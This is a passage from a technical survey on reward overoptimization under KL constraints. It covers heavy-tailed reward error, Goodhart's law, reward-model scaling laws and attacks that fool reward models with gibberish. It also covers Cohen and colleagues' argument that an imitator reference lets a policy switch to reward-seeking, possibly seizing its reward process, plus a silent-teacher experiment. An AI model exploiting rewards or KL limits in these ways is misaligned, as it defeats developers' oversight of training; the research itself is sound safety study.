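When the reward has a maximum, so does the objective, but the KL coefficient $\beta$ needed to restrain the policy can be very large. In the version of the Pareto example that stops at a million, the optimal policy writes top-scoring responses about half the time at $\beta\approx24{,}000$ and nearly always at lower values of $\beta$. A penalty with $\beta\approx24{,}000$ would block almost all ordinary improvement. A Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation would rise by about 0.00003.

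### What training would find

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that policies with low KL divergence and high proxy reward exist, but not that training will reach one. Kwa and colleagues say these policies are only one family among many that score well. They think that in ordinary training with a penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow utility to grow as well.

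The Pareto example suggests why. Suppose a policy gets a reward above a million once in 100,000 responses. Doubling that rate would add another 15 units of reward and another 0.0003 nats of divergence, which is worthwhile at any ordinary KL coefficient. The same holds at nearly every higher rate, so an ideal optimizer would keep raising the rate until the policy wrote almost nothing but such responses, at a divergence of about 41 nats. Developers would easily notice that policy from its divergence, its reward and its text.

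Training also cannot reinforce an extreme response until it has sampled one, so a run of $N$ responses can usually reach a KL divergence of only about $\ln N$ nats in one step. In 100 million responses from the Pareto reference, the largest reward would typically be near 460. The chance that any reward exceeds 1,000 is about 10%, and the chance that any exceeds a million is about one in ten billion.

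Experiments on other tasks confirm that coverage matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce a particular quotation and rewarded them only when they succeeded. Models that had seen the quotation in fine-tuning learned quickly, while the unmodified model, Qwen3-8B Base, never produced it and learned nothing. On a task that required a complete derivation, training raised the success rate from 26.6% to 85.9% for a model that had been taught the derivation, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% for the unmodified model, and a third model remained at zero throughout.

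*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If the base model is hardly better than random guessing at producing a given response, the number of training steps needed to make that response more likely may grow exponentially with the response's length. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, the number of rewards that any algorithm must collect also grows exponentially in the worst case.

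These results are less reassuring about heavy-tailed rewards than about all-or-nothing ones. A heavy-tailed reward is also higher for moderately extreme responses, which can lead the policy towards more extreme ones. Suppose that training on the Pareto reward raises the chance of every response with a reward above 460, under a limit of 0.15 nats. Such responses could then make up about 1.2% of the output. The next 100 million samples would contain over a million of them, and the highest reward among them would typically be about 49,000. Despite the KL limit, this second round would have reached a reward that the reference would produce only once in about $10^{14}$ attempts.

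This calculation assumes that reinforcing the extreme responses the model has seen makes it equally likely to write unseen ones of the same kind. A network would stop near 460 if it only memorized its best samples, but it could go further than calculated if it learned a general method for exploiting the reward, such as making a number in the output larger.

### Training set-ups that favour the failure

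Kwa and colleagues name several set-ups in which they expect the failure, though these are judgements supported by informal arguments rather than further theorems. The clearest is an objective that passes the average reward through a function with a maximum and then subtracts the KL divergence:

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Once the average reward is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the policy's score, so the score can improve only if the policy's divergence falls. With heavy-tailed rewards, the divergence can shrink while the average reward stays arbitrarily high. Every policy close to the best possible score therefore stays close to the reference, and a light-tailed utility stays near its starting value. If $\sigma$ has a maximum of 1, a policy within 0.001 of the best score has a divergence of at most 0.001 nats,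 so a Gaussian utility can rise by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

This objective is unusual because it limits the average reward, which already includes any extreme rewards. If the limit applied to each response's reward before averaging, the rewards could not be heavy-tailed. GRPO's normalization has a similar effect. In a group of 16 responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps each normalized reward below about 3.9, whether the original was a hundred or a million. An extreme response would still be strongly reinforced, but an even more extreme one would be reinforced little more.

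Developers more often cap the KL divergence or adjust a penalty to hold it at a target. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can improve the true quality of its responses, exploit the reward more often, or exploit it more severely. Under a fixed cap, any nats of divergence used to exploit the reward more often are unavailable for improving quality. More severe exploitation increases the reward gained from each nat used for exploitation, so they expect the model to give up quality.

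A policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by giving up very little utility. Suppose, as above, that utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that an exploit has a proxy reward of one million and a probability of $10^{-18}$ under the reference. Using the full KL budget of 1 nat to improve utility would raise it by 1.41. Moving 0.01 nat to the exploit would reduce that gain by 0.007 and add about 310 to the average proxy reward. The policy with the highest average proxy reward would use nearly the whole nat on the exploit and raise utility by only about 0.00004.

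This calculation treats quality and exploitation as independent, and it assumes that the optimizer can find the exploit. Ordinary sampling would not directly find an exploit with a probability of $10^{-18}$, so the danger under a KL limit is greatest when the reward has extreme values that training can approach in stages.

Kwa and colleagues also expect problems with any method that drives the proxy reward to very large values, because high error and high utility may compete. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who study a case where limited resources force a trade-off between the two. In that case, an agent can leave people worse off than before training by taking resources from something its reward ignores, whereas the policies in Corollary 1 leave average utility roughly unchanged.

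## Whether real reward errors are heavy-tailed, and when a KL limit works

When reward error is heavy-tailed, nearly all of a KL budget can go toward increasing the error, leaving utility where it started. When the tail is lighter, the same budget can improve utility a great deal. Kwa and colleagues prove results for both cases. Which result applies depends on the tail and on whether large errors are as common on good responses as on bad ones.

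### When error is independent of utility

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues is the most favourable result. If utility $V$ and error $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ falls to zero.

The optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor does not change the distribution of $V$. Utility therefore has the same distribution as if training had rewarded $V$ itself with the same $\beta$.

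The error still wastes divergence. If utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the best policy within a budget of $B$ nats raises utility by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{1+s^2}}$$

With no error, 10 nats buys 4.5 standard deviations of utility. With an error as variable as the utility, it buys 3.2.

The theorem holds if "light-tailed" is read strictly, to mean that the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as a Gaussian's does. If the error is instead exponential with a mean of 1.5, no optimal policy exists at $\beta=1.5$ or below, so $\beta$ cannot fall to zero. Above 1.5, a Gaussian utility gains $1/\beta$ standard deviations, which is always less than 0.67.

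Theorems 5 and 6 use a simpler model of optimization, in which a program draws responses from the reference until one scores at least $t$, then returns it. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1/\Pr(U\ge t))$.

Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls faster than exponentially, so that $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)\to 0$. If such an error is independent of utility, and utility has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average utility of the selected responses goes to infinity as $t$ rises. For any level $c$, a response with utility below $c$ needs an error above $t-c$ to pass, while a response with utility above $c+1$ passes with an error of $t-c-1$. As $t$ grows, errors above $t-c$ become vanishingly rare compared with errors above $t-c-1$, so the share of selected responses with utility below $c$ goes to zero.

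Theorem 5 gives the opposite result for heavy-tailed errors. It requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws from a subexponential distribution is very large, one draw almost always accounts for it. The theorem also requires the tail of utility to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$. Under these conditions, the average utility of responses scoring above $t$ returns to its reference value as $t$ rises. A response that scores above 1,000 almost certainly does so because of a large error. With the Pareto error used earlier, an extra unit of utility raises the chance of scoring that high by only about 0.3%.

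The table gives the average utility of the selected responses when utility is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors follow the Gaussian, exponential and Pareto distributions with mean 1.5 from the previous section.

| KL divergence | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 nats | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 6.8 nats | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 20.7 nats | 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.003 |

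The exponential case falls between the two theorems, and utility there levels off. With Pareto error, optimizing to 3.6 nats gives a substantial gain in utility, but the gain is gone by 20.7 nats. A KL limit helps in this setting because selection by threshold, unlike the policies in Theorem 1, cannot use a small KL budget to pick out only the most extreme responses.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 65,536. Utility rose throughout when the error was Gaussian. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting at an $n$ of about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, utility never rose much above zero.

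### When error depends on utility

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all need independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. They also show that an obvious weaker assumption is not enough, namely that the error averages zero (so the proxy is unbiased) and is light-tailed at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

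The proxy is then exact on excellent responses and noisy on mediocre ones. A response can score above 10 because its utility is above 10, which has probability roughly $e^{-50}$, or because it is mediocre and has a large error, which has probability roughly $e^{-10}$. Almost all responses that pass the threshold are therefore mediocre, and their average utility stays bounded however high the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because the better of the mediocre responses still pass more often. If error were independent of utility, the limit would be infinite.

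The result is worse if the proxy is instead noisy only on poor responses, those with utility between −2 and −1. Requiring a score above 2 raises average utility to 1.6, at a divergence of 3.5 nats. Requiring a score above 3 gives only 0.5, at 5.7 nats, and requiring a score above 4 gives −1.0, at 7.5 nats. Average utility therefore rises and then falls well below its starting value, although the error is unbiased and nothing in the example has a heavy tail.

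Later work has dropped independence in particular cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, then let goal and error depend on each other. If the two are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average goal among responses scoring above $m$ is approximately

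$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that $a+c$ is positive, so the goal rises with the proxy. They call this case benign because the goal still improves even though its correlation with the proxy fades among the top scorers. Without that assumption, $a+c$ can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the goal falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the proxy rises.

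The paper's abstract is too broad in saying that dependence does not change the outcome when goal and error are both light-tailed. The proof covers only Gaussian pairs that meet the variance condition, and the noisy-band examples are light-tailed pairs that behave quite differently.

The outcome in their heavy-tailed example is worse than in Theorem 5. The goal value is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and responses with a low goal value tend to have large errors. Selecting for high proxy scores therefore drives the average goal value towards zero, the lowest possible value. If the error has the Pareto distribution used above, responses with a proxy score above 100 have an average goal value of about one in a million. A lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster in this example, because a very large error is then a stronger sign of a low goal value.

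### Why true reward fell in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing an imperfect reward. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

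$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods ($\beta'$ is not the penalty coefficient). Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the formula puts the gold score back at its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to about 10.

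The fall is hard to explain if reward models have light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues show that with independent Gaussian noise, true reward must keep rising with proxy reward, at a slope equal to true reward's share of the proxy's variance. They therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

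Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible explanation, that error and utility depend on each other. The band of noise on poor responses works the same way. A reward model is least reliable on strange text, and strange text is mostly bad, so the highest scores increasingly come from bad responses that the model scores too highly. Kwa and colleagues also leave open that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that open ones lack, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Dependence seems more likely, since it produces the same curve without an undetected heavy tail.

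The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods that train directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence and about as well as a quadratic in $d$.

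In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different KL penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. A penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL limit protects true reward by stopping optimization before true reward peaks, and a developer has to know roughly where that peak is.

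Over-optimization does not begin at a fixed KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its peak reward, and larger proxy reward models lost less to over-optimization. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare optimization across methods, and they note that a small, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

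### How large a budget the preference data supports

A recent result ties the useful budget to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as independent draws with Gaussian true rewards, and preference data as $M$ pairwise comparisons. They prove that no policy within a budget of $K$ nats can raise the average true reward by more than

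$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the bound is the square-root law for Gaussian rewards. The second holds because a policy can only pick out good responses that the comparisons reveal, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses.

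Extra divergence beyond about $\ln(2pM)$ nats therefore cannot add true reward and may do harm. With $M=300{,}000$ comparisons, this threshold is 13.3 nats for $p=1$ and 8.7 nats for $p=0.01$. Ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the peak gold score for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth with data than for the square root. The policies were best-of-$n$ selection and exact reweighting of sampled responses, with no training.

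A KL limit chosen this way works for average quality but for little else. On a single prompt, 13.3 nats would be almost enough for the switch from refusing to complying described earlier.

### What the tail measurements show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. This last test is the closest to the theorems, which concern the tail under a sensible reference policy, because a generator of random tokens is not a sensible policy.

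They judged the tails in three ways. A normal probability plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a Gaussian, and an exponential plot does the same for an exponential distribution. The Hill estimator divides each score above a cut-off by the cut-off and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is a power law, the estimate settles at a steady value as the cut-off changes. For the Pareto distribution with $\bar F(x)=x^{-3}$, that value is one third.

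Pythia's scores on random tokens were close to Gaussian, and so were Starling's on the text from Llama. For the Llama text, the exponential plot bent toward a lighter tail, and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They were heavier-tailed than a Gaussian and included one outlier, and the Hill estimate fluctuated around 0.20.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran 1,000 iterations of a gradient-based search for high-scoring sequences. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own text. Producing it 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Choosing ordinary responses with high scores would raise it far more for the same divergence.

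These results make a heavy tail less likely but cannot exclude one. In 16,000 samples, an event with a probability of one in a million has about a 1.6% chance of appearing. A reward model could therefore look Gaussian on all but one response in a million, have a Pareto tail on the rest, and pass every test, and Theorem 1 would still apply to it. The Hill estimator can also miss heavy tails that are not power laws. For example, the Weibull distribution with $\bar F(x)=e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ is heavy-tailed in the sense the theorems need, but its Hill estimate falls towards zero as the cut-off rises.

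A test can also wrongly indicate a heavy tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching such false alarms, and examines the tail for each prompt separately, whereas Kwa and colleagues pooled their samples. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives a clear example of a heavy tail. It drew 10,000 values each from a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed distribution. The Gaussian values spanned a range of less than 10, while the heavy-tailed values included some near 400.

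Newer reward models also look light-tailed on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score 5,000 samples for each of two partial solutions to a competition problem, and found upper tails close to a truncated Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues, whose Weibull example appeared in the previous section, write that common open reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their main training experiments.

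### High scores for meaningless text

A reward model can have light tails on ordinary text and still make extreme errors on other text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce meaningless text that reward models score highly. One target was a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on a standard benchmark for reward models. GPT-5's answers received an average score of 17.5 from this model, while gibberish from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the stronger version, all 800 test outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second reward model failed in a similar way.

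Random tokens scored −3.4 on average on the first model, so it does not give high scores to nonsense in general. Its errors occur on particular patterns that optimization found but sampling would almost never produce. The text with the largest known errors is also useless, which is strong evidence against independence between error and true quality.

This is much weaker evidence of a heavy tail. A tail depends on how likely high scores are under the reference policy, as well as on how high they are, and the attackers trained with no KL penalty. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −10 per token under Llama 2-chat. If gibberish of 2,048 tokens were equally unlikely per token, always writing one such text would require roughly 20,600 nats of KL divergence, for a reward gain of 26 over the GPT-5 answers. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 would subtract 2,060,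 far more than the gain. A coefficient of 0.001, the size common in recipes for reasoning models, would subtract only 21, which is less than the gain. Repetitive gibberish probably requires fewer nats than this, because a model that has started repeating itself assigns high probability to the next repetition.

In their work on heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the attack with a KL penalty. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than a Gaussian's. As divergence increased, the targeted score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. They measured the tail on outputs from the policy being trained in the attack, but the theorems depend on the tail under the reference policy. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty may fail to stop an exploit, but not that Theorem 1 explains why.

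### Which rewards can be heavy-tailed

Scores from a learned reward model usually have no fixed upper limit, so they could behave as if they were heavy-tailed. Measurements so far suggest that they do not on ordinary text. For these rewards, concern about errors concentrated on bad responses is better supported than concern about errors of unlimited size.

A pass-or-fail reward cannot be heavy-tailed, because it has a maximum. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single success probability describes the reward's whole distribution. The results about unlimited proxy reward don't apply to it, although a bounded reward can still favour a switch from refusing to complying that needs only a small KL divergence. Some papers do discuss tails for bounded rewards. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to scores between 0 and 1 by first converting each score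 $r$ to $1/(1-r)$. The estimate describes how responses become rarer near the maximum score, and a large value does not mean that a policy can reach unlimited reward.

Heavy tails are most plausible in rewards based on real-world outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks and receives its profit as reward, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. A reward for speeding up software could behave similarly if it divides the old running time by the new one, because a program that makes the timer record far too short a time could appear a million times faster.

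If the true utility is profit, it may be heavy-tailed too, and a KL limit then controls neither the utility nor the error. If utility and error are independent and the optimizer selects by threshold, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail.

Developers can make any reward light-tailed by clipping it to a fixed range. Researchers working on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues consider this harmless when the reward only approximated the true goal anyway, but warn that it creates a new error when the large values are accurate. If a developer clips a trading agent's losses at $1,000, the agent has no reason to prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1 million.

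## Paying once for a change that lasts the whole episode

How well a KL limit works depends on its reference policy. Developers would like to keep a trained model close to people they trust, but nobody can write down how likely a person is to take each action, so they use a model that has learned to imitate people as the reference. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* how this weakens the limit. A careful imitator leaves some probability on acts that the people would never take, because their past behaviour cannot rule those acts out in new situations. Reinforcement learning can then make such an act common. Once the trained model starts the act, the imitator's predictions shift towards it, so continuing adds almost no divergence.

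### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Training an imitator on the behaviour of the trusted people, whose policy is $\tau$, lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is large when the imitator gives a low probability to things the people often do. A KL penalty limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The developers care about $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which can be large even when the other two are small. This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns within 10 miles of a third must be within 20 miles of each other.

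Cohen and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose the people never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it one time in a thousand. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

A less extreme case gives a better idea of the practical loss. If the people press the button one time in a billion and the imitator presses it one time in a thousand, a policy that presses it half the time has a divergence of 2.8 nats from the imitator and 9.7 nats from the people. If the 2.8-nat limit were measured from the people instead, the policy could press the button no more than about 16% of the time.

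### How one payment covers a whole episode

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that predicts by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior weight on each of many candidate models of the people. After each observed action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions.

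A mixture of two models shows the effect. Suppose the reference is a mixture of an ordinary teacher, who gives an empty reply 1% of the time, and a silent teacher, who always does and has a weight of one in a thousand. If a policy always gives empty replies, the first adds 4.5 nats of divergence, the second 2.3, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.001. The additions shrink because each empty reply is evidence for the silent teacher, and after three of them the mixture gives another empty reply a probability close to one. The total never exceeds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, however many replies there are. If the reference instead gave every reply the same 1.1% chance of being empty, regardless of what came before, 100 empty replies would add 451 nats.

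The ideal version of this imitator is Solomonoff induction. Its candidates are all computer programs, and a program of $\ell$ bits has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. The description length of a thing, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs about a million bits. Simple behaviour therefore starts with a relatively large weight, even if no person has ever behaved that way.

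### The theorem step by step

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues applies just after an event $E$ that has never happened before. An event here is any condition on the history that a program can check, such as the agent being about to email the White House. Let $v$ be any target below the highest average reward achievable from that point, as the mixture predicts it, and let $\xi(h)$ be the probability that the mixture gave to the history $h$ so far. Then some policy earns more than $v$ on average, with a divergence for the rest of its life below

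$$\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\big]\ln 2\ \text{ nats}$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward and $d$ is a constant. The published theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true. The proof supports the version above.

The proof begins with a reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$, which searches for actions until it finds a plan worth more than $v$. We can then modify any program in the mixture by adding an instruction to follow the original program until $E$ happens and $\pi^*$ afterwards. This instruction has to describe the reward, the event, the target and the search, and its length in bits is $\Delta$, the sum in the brackets.

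Each modified program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than its original, so its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data about the people cannot change the ratio of their weights before then. When $E$ happens, the modified programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict that the people will act like $\pi^*$. The mixture therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it. This means the log ratio of $\pi^*$'s probability to the mixture's is at most $\Delta\ln 2$ for a sequence of any length, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of these log ratios.

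A policy can use this opening by imitating the reference exactly until something unprecedented happens. By the chain rule, this imitation adds no divergence, so the entire budget is still available at that point.

More training data helps only by including more simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. This helps surprisingly little, because Proposition 2 shows that the description length of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step. A round-numbered step such as $10^{12}$ has a short description even though no data set has reached it. However, the proposition allows that event to lie very far in the future, and an agent with a limited lifetime might never reach it.

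The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ stays small even when the history is long and its probability $\xi(h)$ is tiny. We can adjust $v$ to make the product simple, so the program needs only a rough value of $\xi(h)$. Fixing $v$ to within 1% takes about 7 bits, and giving the scale of a number as small as $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ takes about 20 more, plus a few to mark where the description ends. The bound therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the history.

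Cohen and colleagues find that other measures behave much worse than KL divergence when used as limits, so they do not conclude that KL is the wrong one to limit. One example is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit of 0.01, a policy can move 1% of its probability to whatever earns the most reward, even if the reference would never do it. They prove (Theorem 2) that under such a limit only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL limit at least rules out anything with zero probability under the reference.

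### What the ideal imitator leaves open

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but even a short program is large compared with a KL budget of 20 nats, which is 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary text. If the added code took 300 bytes, the bound would be about 1,660 nats, which would rule out nothing under a 20-nat budget. The theorem matters for agents that run for a very long time under a limit that grows with each token. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, the limit reaches 1,660 nats after about 33,000 tokens.

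The theorem shows only that a policy can earn nearly the highest reward, so the harm is also an assumption. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent could best secure such a reward by taking control of the process that assigns it, and that this would be dangerous.

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer, and a trained network only approximates a Bayesian mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much this matters. On average over environments, a predictor whose loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal makes only slightly larger errors. But in an environment with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be of order $\eta/w$. Their construction uses an opening that has a very low probability under the mixture, such as one in a million. If a model replaced its next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips, its average loss would rise by at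 most 0.01 bits.

Low training loss doesn't tell a developer whether a real model still resembles the ideal imitator after an unprecedented event. The model might give reward-seeking behaviour much less or much more probability than the theorem requires. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, adds that an agent's choices determine which situations its predictive model faces, and that planning draws the agent towards situations where the model is too optimistic. Even a model with the lowest possible training loss can make arbitrary predictions in situations that its training never reached.

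### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the reference policy. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

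The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty on each token but could not find a workable coefficient. The reward outweighed the penalty once the policy discovered a good strategy, and a larger coefficient stopped the policy from learning at all. They replaced the penalty with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, their network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and a custom operation mixed the network's preferred distribution with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence equalled that amount. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned much less than the others.

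With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent exchange uses few tokens. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens, 200 tokens would hold 25 of them and earn 12.5, while five cheerful replies of ordinary length could earn at most 5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few replies, and after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Most of the divergence from this change also came at the moment of the switch. With 10 nats, the teacher did not have enough budget to change the spacing and was silent less reliably, but it used nearly all its budget to become silent.

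GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

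Cohen and colleagues argue that the silent teacher is further from real people than from Mixtral. If a policy with a divergence of 10 nats from its reference always does something, the reference must do it at least once in about 22,000 times. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess about the training data. Web text contains forms and templates with nothing after a label, so some of Mixtral's probability for silence may come from real examples. The figure of 22,000 is also only a rough guide, because the 10-nat policy was not always silent.

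The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple behaviour, since a short run of empty replies was enough to change the reference's predictions for the rest of the episode. It does not test the claim that reward-seeking has a short description because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event and no search for a plan.

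### Total divergence and divergence per token

The researchers then trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower average might suggest more normal behaviour. The switch still happened near the start, so a longer episode just had more text after the switch.

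A policy with a KL divergence of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one with 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the 20-nat policy was silent much more consistently. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL divergence.

The gap between the divergence allowed and the divergence needed grows with the length of the task. A limit of 0.039 nats per token allows 10 nats in a short conversation but 39,000 in an agent's run of a million tokens, while a lasting change of behaviour needs no more divergence in the longer task. Dividing the run into sessions with separate limits would not help if the agent keeps its history. The reference model is conditioned on the same history, so after one silent session it would predict silence in the next, and the policy could use the new session's limit for another change.

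However, a fixed limit on total divergence can block useful changes that add a little divergence at every token, such as a different writing style. Allowing 0.01 nats per token for a million tokens would require a limit of 10,000 nats, which is too high to prevent a large change in any single decision.

### A reference that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy. It comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely people are to take each action. The imitator keeps every model whose current weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models weighted at least as heavily as that model. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Where these models disagree, the assigned probabilities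 add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to choose.

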